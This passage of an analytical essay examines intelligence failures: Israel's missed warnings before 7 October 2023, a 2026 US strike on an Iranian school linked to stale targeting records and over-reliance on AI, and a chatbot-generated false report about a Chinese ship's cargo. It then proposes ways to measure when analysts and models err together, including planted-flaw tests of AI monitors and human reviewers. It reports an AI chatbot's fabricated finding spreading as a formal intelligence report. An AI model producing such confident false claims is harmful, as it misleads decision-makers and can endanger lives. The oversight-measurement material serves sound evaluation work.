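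Israel had obtained an outline of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and a more detailed version, which the military called "Jericho Wall", in May 2022. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that most senior officers who discussed it read it as a guide to the forces Hamas hoped to build rather than an operation it might soon carry out. The plan went well beyond the worst surprise attack that Israel's Southern Command had prepared for, in which several dozen attackers would cross at six to eight places. Most intelligence resources went to the threat from rockets.

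Some officers who reviewed the plan in the year before the attack did not know about the 2018 version. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, has said he did not know about the plan at all. The Israeli military had evidence of the same intention from different years, but some of its commanders saw only the latest piece. This mistake with provenance differed from the one in the Iraq case, where agencies counted one source several times. People familiar with the inquiry told Ynetnews that commanders might have asked for more troops if they had known how long Hamas had been developing the plan.

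One warning came from a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, whom the military identifies only as V. She had translated the plan and noticed that Hamas's exercises followed it. In July 2023, according to Ynet (2026), she described an exercise in which two companies of Hamas's assault force had practised taking over a kibbutz and killing cadets at a military college. The fighters had shouted the verse that opened the written plan. A few weeks or days before the attack, she warned in an email that it was "no longer a plan only on paper" (quoted by the US research institute IDA).

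V had a good reason to connect the exercises with the plan, but her superiors could also have suspected confirmation bias, since she had worked on the document herself. They could have tested that suspicion by giving the recordings to analysts who had not read the plan. But by late September, staff had fully analysed only four of the exercises and had given about 90% of the material only a first listening. Ynet attributes this to an apparent staff shortage.

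On 26 September, the Gaza Division, the army formation responsible for the border, discussed how it would get warning of a raid. The organisers did not invite V, who had written with her commander that existing sources might not give warning in time. Others in the division's intelligence staff thought the exercises were routine training and reflected only a long-term aim, and their view prevailed. Late that month, teams assigned to challenge the military's assumptions also largely believed that Hamas did not want escalation.

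Other agencies were less certain. On 21 September, the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, judged that Hamas was careful to avoid being drawn into a military confrontation but was not deterred from one if it became necessary. Ynet reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later quoted only the part about caution when he defended his record. That part alone seems to support the belief that Hamas was deterred.

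### The night before the attack

The Israeli military later identified five signs of unusual Hamas activity on the night of 6 October, according to Israel365 News. Al Jazeera's *What Has The Report Into Israeli Military Failures On October 7 Said* describes several warnings from that night. Officers reported that Hamas had activated many Israeli SIM cards and that its rocket forces were making suspicious movements. Female soldiers who watched the border told their commanders about unusual activity there. Commanders relied instead on "reassuring signs" that Hamas was holding an exercise.

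Earlier alarms can affect how officials read a new one. Michigan Public (2025) reports that officials discounted the SIM card activations because a similar number had occurred a year earlier. Checking how often a sign appears in quiet times is good practice, but one earlier case gives only a rough idea of the sign's base rate and little idea of how likely several signs are to appear together.

If five signs were independent and each appeared on one quiet night in 20, all five would appear together on about one quiet night in 3.2 million. But the signs were probably not independent, since a single exercise could cause them all. Officers needed to know how often all the signs had appeared together without an attack, which they could not learn by comparing only the SIM cards.

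Knowing about a weakness did not protect people from it. Zitun writes in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that an officer who had described in 2022 how Hamas might achieve surprise reportedly made the same misreadings himself at about 3 a.m. on 7 October 2023.

### A barrier that needed soldiers

Israel had built an expensive barrier around Gaza, with cameras and other sensors. All Israel News reports that the barrier's designers meant it to deal with periodic riots, not a large invasion. It still gave the army a false sense of security, and commanders reduced the number of troops on the border, especially at weekends. The military's investigators concluded that Israel had relied too heavily "on intelligence, barriers, and defensive measures alone" (quoted in Dawn, 2025).

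The Gaza barrier depended on warning from the intelligence services, so the two protections were less independent than they looked. If intelligence missed one large attack in ten, and thinly spread forces failed to stop nine in ten of the attacks it missed, 9% of all large attacks would get through. The Suez Canal defences of 1973 depended on warning in the same way.

Remote sensors can also fail together. The New York Times reported in October 2023 that Hamas drones had attacked communications towers that served both the border cameras and the remote-controlled guns. According to Ynetnews' *IDF probe*, a military inquiry into the fall of one outpost found that Hamas had disabled intelligence-gathering systems in the area at the start of the attack. The troops there had trained mainly for disturbances at the fence.

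The sensors had worked the evening before the attack, when observers saw something unusual and reported it. The military had used technology instead of paying attention. Cameras are of little use if commanders do not act on what observers see, as are recordings that nobody has time to study.

### Did automated tools cause the failure in 2023?

The evidence about automated tools is much weaker than the evidence about the barrier. According to Israel National News, Major General Roni Numa, who leads the military's inquiry into Jericho Wall, said at an event in 2026 that some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace people who listened to Arabic. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, a pan-Arab newspaper, reports that he contrasted such software with a specialist who understands the language and culture and can interpret what she hears.

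Numa's remarks are evidence of what some officers believed, but they do not establish that software mistranslated a warning or that a unit replaced the listener who would have caught one. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios about a year before the attack, and Ynet says V later helped restore monitoring of tactical material. Confidence in automation could have contributed to the decision to stop, but so could other priorities and a shortage of staff.

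The table shows how the main contributions fit the framework. The entries on the listening devices and transcription software are less certain than the others.

| Contribution | October 1973 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Analysts read the build-up to fit an old belief about Egypt, and earlier build-ups made it seem familiar | Officers believed that Hamas was deterred and saw its plan and exercises as long-term preparation |
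| Organisational | One body made every assessment, and the army planned around its promise of warning | Junior analysts had little influence, knowledge of the earlier plan did not reach some commanders, and few troops guarded the border |
| Technological | Leaders may have trusted listening devices that were not fully in use | Commanders relied on the barrier and remote sensors, and some units expected software to replace listeners |
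| How they interacted | A common cause misled everyone who used the assessment, while the promise of warning weakened other checks | The belief weakened attention to the evidence, and the barrier made the lack of troops seem acceptable |

### How firm are the findings about 2023?

The military published its first main investigations in February 2025. *The verdict is clear* (Shoval, 2025) counts 77 reports by 238 investigators, but notes the criticism that the chief of staff was in effect investigating himself. A later committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of the main investigations. According to Ynetnews, it judged nine thorough and reliable, 11 partial, and five unfit for learning lessons. The investigation of the night before the attack was among the worst.

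Israel National News reports that Turgeman's committee also found that the military had not adequately investigated its handling of intelligence reports or of Jericho Wall. The committee still had enough evidence to conclude that direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", as quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. The mistaken belief about Hamas and the weak border defences are well established, since several inquiries agree on both and the attack itself exposed the defences. Accounts of who knew what during the night deserve more caution.

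### Was surprise avoidable?

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet in 1941, gives a reason to be cautious about blaming analysts. She argued that the United States had plenty of useful signals but that they were mixed with noise, meaning irrelevant or misleading information. Reports that are clearly signals after an attack may support several explanations before it.

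Egypt's secrecy made signals of the 1973 attack especially hard to find. Two days before the war, at least 93% of Egyptian officers did not know that it was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. They thought the preparations were an exercise, so an intercepted conversation between two of them would probably have sounded like talk about an exercise.

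Wohlstetter never claimed that information was missing at Pearl Harbor, so Turgeman's finding that Israel had enough information in 2023 does not refute her argument. V's emails are a stronger objection, because V picked out the important evidence and explained it before the attack. But the public knows about V because she was right. Judging fairly how her superiors should have responded also requires looking at the warnings from other junior analysts that proved wrong.

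In a 1978 article in *World Politics*, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that some intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, leaders interpret it through their own beliefs, and a remedy for one mistake tends to encourage another. If Israel had called up its reserves for every Egyptian build-up, it would have been ready in October 1973. But this policy would first have produced three costly false alarms, which might have persuaded the government to ignore the fourth build-up.

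Betts's argument is a good reason to prepare for surprise, which the army had failed to do in 1973. It still allows that some failures were avoidable and that better checks could make failures rarer. In October 2026, the Israeli military said it would prepare for an enemy's capabilities instead of its intentions and update its attack scenarios every six months, according to Fabian's *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7, IDF chief says military*. This makes defence less dependent on judging what an enemy intends, but it is expensive because an enemy may go years without using its ability to attack.

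Hindsight bias affects the researchers as well. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of a little-known historical conflict and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Someone who reads V's warning today cannot easily judge how it looked among other reports in September 2023.

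Studying only missed attacks can also give a false idea of which way analysts usually err. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, argues from psychological research that warning analysts will tend to overestimate risks, partly because imagining a crisis in detail makes it seem more likely. He adds that events that are hard to imagine may seem less likely than they are. Hamas's invasion plan may have seemed unlikely for this reason to officers who expected only a small raid.

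### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with a list of situations that looked dangerous at the time, whether or not an attack followed. It would include Egypt's build-ups of 1971, 1972 and May 1973 as well as the one that led to war. A forecaster who judged all four to be exercises would have been right three times, so accuracy alone would not show whether a forecaster had skill or simply always predicted peace. The list should also include successful warnings, such as the US and British warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

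Researchers would then need to count how often each supposed cause appeared in every kind of case. Suppose a junior analyst dissents before 90% of attacks and also in 30% of quiet periods. Researchers who studied only failures would find ignored dissent in almost every case. But if one period in 100 leads to an attack, only about 3% of the dissents would precede one. A dissent would still triple the odds of an attack, which would justify re-examining the evidence but not mobilising an army.

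People who judge the evidence should not know how each case ended. They could receive only the reports available on a given date, with names and places disguised, and estimate the chance of an attack. This would work better for obscure cases than for October 1973 or October 2023, which most analysts would recognise even with the details disguised.

Some outcomes are also hard to classify. Ynetnews reports that Hamas came close to carrying out its plan at least twice in the two years before the attack, around Jewish holidays in the spring. If V had raised the alarm then, her warning would have looked false, even though the danger was real. Counting such nights as harmless would make the signs of an attack seem less informative than they were.

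An independent inquiry could obtain the secret records needed to check how often the signs seen on 6 October 2023 had appeared on earlier nights when no attack followed. In November 2026, Israel's parliament voted 65 to 50 in a preliminary reading for a state commission with power to summon witnesses, according to Karmel's *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures*. The bill still needed three more readings, according to Arab News' *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu*. The commission would examine events from the end of the 2014 Gaza war, so its investigators could include those earlier nights.

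## How did false intelligence about a school and a ship reach US forces in 2026?

During its war with Iran in 2026, the US military treated false intelligence as true. This was the opposite of the mistake in both Israeli cases, where officers explained away real evidence of an attack. On the first day of the war, US forces struck a school that their records described as a naval facility. That spring they prepared to board a Chinese ship after a false report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Most of the public evidence about the school and the ship comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN, so the details are less certain than in the Iraq case, where two official inquiries published their findings.

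### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, as the United States began its campaign, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Reports of the death toll differ. In early April, Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Bloomberg's reporting in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, gives an estimated 120 children and nearly 200 people in all. A later Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, gives at least 123 children and more than 150 people. The counts of children are close, so the totals differ mostly in the number of adults killed.

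The error began years before the war. People familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that US records described the site as a naval facility of the elite wing of Iran's military. An analyst studying possible targets noticed that the site had changed and noted this in a digital tool in 2019. That tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

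The New York Times had reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. It also reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. If so, the images dated from about 2019, the year of the analyst's remark, and may already have shown the changes. Someone looking at them without knowing the label might have recognised a school.

### Why nobody corrected the record

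The later reviewers may have missed the school, or they may have noticed it and left a correction where nobody else would read it. If four reviewers each had an even chance of noticing the wrong label and worked independently, there would be a 6% chance that all four missed it. If each mainly confirmed the existing record, their failures would be linked, and the chance would rise to 21% at THERP's "high" level of dependence. The 2019 remark could have weakened that link by giving the next reviewer something specific to look for.

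The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. In 2020, the GAO, Congress's auditor, described it as "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Pentagon targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source, according to the Los Angeles Times.

MIDB is also the national database for target lists and for no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. Staff who checked a target against the no-strike list could therefore have been checking one part of MIDB against another. If MIDB recorded the school only as a naval facility, that entry would have made the school look like a target and also kept it off the no-strike list.

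Planners had good reason to expect outdated entries in the targeting data. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s, some US targeting data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. In 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, the agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets there, and it took them more than a year to update the critical information.

US doctrine provides one more check, called target vetting, in which officials examine the intelligence behind a target, including new images and any disagreement about what the target is. Vetting is optional, although one former senior official called skipping it for the opening day of a campaign "unthinkable". The Los Angeles Times reports that US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the operation, vetted targets before the war. That does not establish that anyone vetted this target or used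 a recent image to do so. Vetting could also have missed the analyst's disagreement, because it was outside the database.

### What part did AI play at Minab?

Within days of the school strike, critics suspected that AI was to blame, partly because of earlier reports that US forces had used Anthropic's model Claude in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed people instead. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike.

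These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because people created the record and failed to correct it, and people also decide how far to rely on software. But the later account includes AI as a contributor to the failure, which the earlier one ruled out.

The main system was US company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data for military operations. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports, from an interview with Bloomberg's Katrina Manson, that more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 afterwards. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The Maven figures measure the software's processing capacity and do not show that it selected the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands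 of targets* also cites reports that the military used AI at scale to select targets in this war, but those reports concern the campaign as a whole.

A rough calculation shows how speed can weaken a check. Suppose a person needs 30 minutes to compare a target's record with a recent image. Checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts, and checking 5,000 takes more than 300 shifts. If the same number of people must check the longer list in the same time, each target gets six minutes instead of 30. They also have more mistakes to find. If 1% of records are badly out of date, a list of 1,000 targets includes about ten wrong ones, and a list of 5,000 includes about 50.

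Some staff reportedly expected Maven to catch stale intelligence. A system that takes its labels from the official database will repeat an old label unless it is designed to check labels against other evidence. Staff who believe the system does this have less reason to check the labels themselves. Palantir has denied responsibility for the strike. Even if the software worked as designed, the military still had to make sure its staff knew what Maven did not check.

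Old records led to a similar mistake long before modern AI. In May 1999, a US aircraft aiming for a Yugoslav military supply office bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead, killing three people. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that the databases used to check targets did not contain the embassy's correct location. One intelligence officer had doubted the target, but the strike went ahead. The strike on Minab could therefore have happened without AI. Whether AI made it more likely depends on what staff believed Maven was checking and how much time they had to check for themselves.

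### Staff cuts and an unpublished investigation

The Pentagon had also cut the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. In September, DeCamp reports, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. It accused him of having "dismantled the Department's civilian-harm mitigation infrastructure" before the strike and removed the most senior military lawyers. The resolution is not neutral evidence, because its purpose is to make a case against Hegseth. The cuts cannot explain why nobody acted on the remark in the years after 2019, but they may have removed people who would have asked for a newer picture in 2026.

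Centcom's commander ordered an investigation led by an Air Force general from outside the command. The team submitted it in April, according to Bloomberg's sources. CNN reported in July that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In mid-October the Pentagon had still not published the investigation's report, and sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. President Trump has said it may never be possible to determine fault and that he does not think the United States was to blame.

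A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completion. But in October a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on, although other officials called it nearly complete. The 30 days would not start until the Pentagon agreed that the investigation was finished. Delay is also a practical problem because records for other sites may be equally outdated.

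### The report about a Chinese ship

CNN reported the second case on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

The report came from an analyst at a US special operations command. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, which summarises CNN's account, the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

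The military planned to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and found the mistake about the cargo.

Even a fairly accurate chatbot could produce such a false alarm. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries parts for a nuclear weapon, and a chatbot flags 90% of those ships but also flags one in 1,000 of the others. Among 10,000 ships, it would flag an average of 0.9 that carry the parts and about ten that don't, so a flagged ship would have about an 8% chance of carrying them. If the analyst had other grounds for suspicion that raised the starting chance to one in 1,000, the figure would be about 47%. Both figures would justify a closer look at the manifest, but not a report that stated the cargo as a fact.

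CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying. The chatbot may have invented a nuclear item or mistaken an ordinary industrial item for one. Anyone who opened the manifest might have noticed an invented item, but identifying a mistaken one could have required a specialist, as it did with Iraq's aluminium tubes.

It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. This affects how secure the secret material was and whether anyone kept a log of the conversation, but it may matter less for accuracy. A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

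### How the report gained authority

Military readers trust a standard intelligence report partly because its form suggests that a trained person has weighed the sources. A chatbot can reproduce the form without weighing them. If 95 of every 100 earlier reports in this form had been right, a reader could reasonably be about 95% confident in the next one, as long as the agency produced it the same way. But that record would be little help in judging a report whose main finding came from a chatbot.

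Mixing the sources may have given the claim about the ship's cargo more authority. If the secret intercepts showed only the ship's route, and the cargo claim came from a chatbot's reading of the manifest, a reader of the combined report could easily have thought the intercepts supported the cargo claim too.

Accounts differ on who combined the sources. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed the chatbot both secret and public information, while other versions of CNN's story say the chatbot combined them. If the analyst chose the material, he or she could have said where each item came from, but if the chatbot searched for it, a reviewer would need its log to find out what it had used and left out.

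### Many reports of one story

Several outlets repeated CNN's story within days but added no independent evidence that the incident happened. Much of the coverage of Minab also adds no independent evidence, because DeCamp, the Los Angeles Times and The Straits Times all rely on Bloomberg for their accounts of the investigation.

The ship story also became more definite as outlets retold it. In Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026), four sources described plans to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were in the air. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes the whole account to four sources. Report.az quotes one person as saying that the AI-generated report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", but The Indian Express attributes the two remarks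 to different people. A summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the analyst for misidentifying the cargo, while other accounts blame the chatbot.

CNN's story may still be true. Its four sources agreed on the main points, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. The claim about war is weaker because it is one person's judgement of what might have followed. Boarding the ship could have caused a dangerous confrontation, but leaders in Washington and Beijing would still have had to decide what to do next.

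### More users, but no common rules

In January 2026, Hegseth announced an AI strategy for the US military. He promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", and a memo called for giving three million military and civilian staff access to AI models at every classification level, Hindustan Times reports. Supporters argue that AI speeds up decisions and that the United States must not fall behind China.

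Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Some variety is reasonable because commands do different work, but a commander who receives a report from another command needs to know what checks it has passed, and a common standard would make that clear. Outlook India reports that one source familiar with military policy complained of "no real guidance" on how human oversight of AI would stop strikes from killing civilians or friendly troops.

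Even rare mistakes happen often when enough people use a tool. If 1% of the three million staff each ask a chatbot one factual question a day, and one answer in 1,000 is seriously wrong, they will get 30 such answers a day. If checks catch 99% of them, about two a week will still get through.

One of CNN's sources said similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and some officials said the tools pressured analysts to produce reports faster. Several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India. This fits the experiment in which more experienced pathology professionals relied less on AI, but the sources were only giving their impressions. Training young analysts to be more sceptical would do little if their managers kept judging them by speed.

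### How the errors interacted

The table applies the framework to both cases. The entries depend on press accounts, and the Pentagon's report could change those for Minab.

| Interaction | The school in Minab | The Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | An old label in the database led planners to treat a school as a military target | A chatbot's mistake entered a report, and the report led to a planned boarding |
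| Common cause | MIDB supplied both the target lists and the no-strike lists | Everyone who received the report relied on the same identification of the cargo |
| Feedback loop | No known loop | No known loop |
| Weakened check | Staff reportedly expected Maven to catch stale intelligence | The standard form suggested that someone had already verified the finding |
| Offsetting | Nothing known that corrected the label before the strike | Officials examined the report before the boarding |

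Minab is the stronger example of compounding error. An old record, a remark in an unlinked tool and a belief that software would catch outdated data could each have been harmless without the others. Staff who knew that Maven did not check how old a record was might have looked for a newer picture. The evidence that these errors compounded is still incomplete, because it depends on unnamed people's accounts of what staff expected.

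The ship case is a clear cascade, because the chatbot made a mistake and the analyst passed it on. There is less evidence that human and machine biases reinforced each other. If the analyst asked a leading question, such as whether the cargo could be part of a nuclear programme, the wording might have helped produce the answer. A log of the conversation would show whether the question was leading.

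The late review worked partly because one suspicious ship attracted attention. Boarding a Chinese vessel was unusual and obviously risky, whereas the school was one of more than 1,000 targets. The review was a dependable safeguard if a rule required officials to check the sources before any boarding. If it took place only because someone happened to have doubts, another team might have gone ahead. The public hears about false reports mainly when someone catches them or they cause visible harm, so one success is little evidence of how many go unnoticed.

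### Which single change would have broken the chain?

The obvious remedy for Minab, connecting the analyst's tool to the targeting database, would have made the 2019 remark available, but someone would still have had to read it and change the label. Later reviews did not change the label, so the remark might have gone unread in the database too.

A stronger rule would bar planned strikes on a fixed site until someone had looked at a recent picture and recorded what the site was now used for. Seven-year-old imagery would not have met this requirement. Without the requirement for a recent picture, any of the later reviews could have renewed the old label. These checks would take many hours, as the North Korean update showed. But the United States chose when to begin its campaign, so planners could have checked the opening day's targets first. Because the sites were fixed, they could also have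 postponed strikes on any they had not checked.

Software could make the work more manageable. The Los Angeles Times describes an automated system that would compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag mismatches for a person to review. It reports that the Pentagon has introduced a similar AI effort. If the system flagged 50 of 1,000 targets, people could review those in 25 hours at 30 minutes each, instead of 500 hours for the whole list. Public maps can be wrong, and an enemy could label a base as a school, so targets without a flag would still need a recent picture. Without one, staff would repeat the mistake they reportedly made with Maven.

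In the ship case, labeling the report as written with AI help might have made readers more careful. But the label would not have shown which claim was wrong, and readers might have stopped noticing such labels once most reports had them. Forbidding analysts to use chatbots would have prevented this particular mistake, but it would also have ruled out whatever useful work chatbots do, and people misidentify cargo too.

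The best single change would have been for a second person to compare the claim about the cargo with the manifest before the analyst's report went out. That person would have needed the original document as well as the chatbot's account of it, and perhaps help from a specialist in nuclear materials. The officials who stopped the operation found the mistake only after the military had begun preparing to act.

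## How can an organisation measure whether its people and models fail together?

To learn how often errors like the false report about the Chinese ship get through, an organisation needs many decisions whose correct answers it knows. For each one, it has to record whether the model was wrong and whether the analyst was wrong, because it can't tell from their separate accuracy scores how often both were wrong on the same case.

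### What separate accuracy scores hide

Suppose an office tests a model and an analyst on 1,000 old cases where the office knows whether a force was preparing to attack. The analyst sees the model's answer before she gives her final answer.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Analyst wrong | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

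Across 1,000 cases, the model is right 90% of the time and the analyst 85%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 15 cases (10% × 15% = 1.5%). They are both wrong in 60, four times as many. Their accuracy scores would be the same if they were both wrong in no cases, or in 100.

The difference matters most when the two agree. They agree on 870 cases and are wrong on 60 of those, about 7%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 780 cases and be wrong on 15 of those, about 2%. A commander who assumed independence would think an agreed judgement was less than a third as likely to be wrong as it is.

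Real data show the same pattern. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Groups of three people working without AI were right on 62.5% of the questions, and the model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, whereas the figure would have been 13% if their errors had been independent.

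When people instead chose from three answers suggested by Sonnet, their accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But they were right on only 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, down from 36.7%, so the share of questions that both got wrong rose to about 28%. A different kind of help, from Google's Gemini, raised people's accuracy to 64.5%, but the share that they and Gemini both got wrong also rose, from about 23% to 29%. An office that tracked only its analysts' accuracy would have counted the Gemini result as a success and missed the rise in shared errors.

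Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that the help caused the change. They also compared people's answers with those each model gave on its own, which could differ from the suggestions people saw. They chose tasks that are hard for models, so the rates would be lower on easier tasks.

Even people who recommend measuring joint failure sometimes assume that human and AI errors are independent. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that safety depends on how often a person and an AI miss the same hazard. But its worked example multiplies their separate error rates to calculate that a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70% would together miss 6%. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of people and models had a correlation of about 0.41. At that correlation, the pair in the example would miss about 13.5%.

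When an analyst and a model are both wrong, the analyst may have followed the model's bad advice, or the case may have been hard for both. A table of joint errors does not show which. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found that people's and language models' errors were positively correlated on real forecasting questions. Telling a model to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. To find out how much the advice adds to the joint errors, an office needs to know what the analyst thought before she saw it.

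### Recording judgements before and after the advice

The analyst first reads the evidence without seeing the model's output and enters her judgement. Software locks that entry and then shows her the model's answer. She enters a final judgement, and the office adds the correct answer when it becomes known. The next table shows the results of this procedure for the same 1,000 invented cases.

| | Model right (900 cases) | Model wrong (100 cases) |
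|---|---|---|
| Analyst right before the advice | 756 | 64 |
| Analyst right after the advice | 810 | 40 |
| Switched to the model's answer | 54 of 144 | 24 of 64 |

The model's advice raised the analyst's accuracy from 82% to 85%, but it also raised the number of cases in which both were wrong from 36 to 60. Chance, hard cases and shared sources account for the first 36. The other 24 are errors she made only because she saw the model's answer.

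She switched to the model's advice in 37.5% of the cases where it was right and she was wrong, and in 37.5% of the cases where it was wrong and she was right. The equal rates mean she could not tell good advice from bad. She gained only because the model was more accurate than she was, and if its accuracy fell below hers, the same habit would make her less accurate.

The denominator has to include only the cases where advice could change an answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* points out that when a person's first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. Rosbach and colleagues calculated their 7% figure for pathologists by dividing by all aided judgements. By that method, this analyst's rate of switching to wrong advice would be only 2.4%.

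Some simpler measures can mislead. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, suggests comparing how often reviewers override a machine with how often the machine is wrong. The analyst's final answer differs from the model's in 130 of 1,000 cases, and the model is wrong in 100. Because these rates are close, she seems to be about as sceptical as she should be, but she is right in only 40 of the 130 disagreements.

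The timing of the second judgement also affects the result. After a gap of two weeks, as in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, an analyst's answers may change through ordinary inconsistency. Asking again immediately avoids this, but she may defend an answer she has just committed to. Either way, the method measures only cases that reach her, so it cannot detect an attack that the model never flagged. Her first answers may also gradually drift towards the model's bias, as people's did in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, in which case the "before" column would no longer record unaided judgement.

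### Planting cases with known answers

Airports have the longest experience with seeded cases. Their system, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if he suspects a threat, and the software tells him at once whether it had planted one. If it had, he looks at the bag again without the false image, and if it had not, staff search the bag. Airports usually do this with 1–4% of bags. The results give them a score for each screener, and the planted images keep screeners in practice, which matters because people are worse at noticing things they rarely see.

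Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many are needed to measure one screener's skill. About 100 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. That is adequate for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as ordering someone to retrain, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. A reliability of 0.9 took 481.

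These numbers are hard to reach in an intelligence office. An analyst who handles ten cases a day, of which 3% are planted, would need about 333 working days to see 100 planted cases. A team of 20 such analysts would together see 100 in about 17 days. Planted cases are therefore a practical way to measure how often a team and its model fail together, though grading a single analyst with them is slow.

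Buser and colleagues also checked the scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on planted images were more likely to catch the real items. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the planted ones. One reason may be that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and only 8% for those projected onto bags.

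Scores can also rise because people come to recognise the test items. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much of the increase came from skill rather than familiarity. As more screeners approached a perfect score, it became harder to tell them apart, and by the last six months reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score nears 90%.

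A warning office could build its planted cases from old files. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing AI judgement in science that would transfer well. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and introduces a single known error. The tester then compares results under neutral instructions with results under instructions to audit. In the rail yard example, the error could be an out-of-date database entry for the brigade. The office would send the file through the model, the analyst and the reviewer and record who noticed the error first, if anyone did. If the team finds it only when asked to check, the team has the skill but does not use it in ordinary work.

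*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI developers, the share of planted flaws that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss. It reports that nobody has yet published such a test of the human reviewers.

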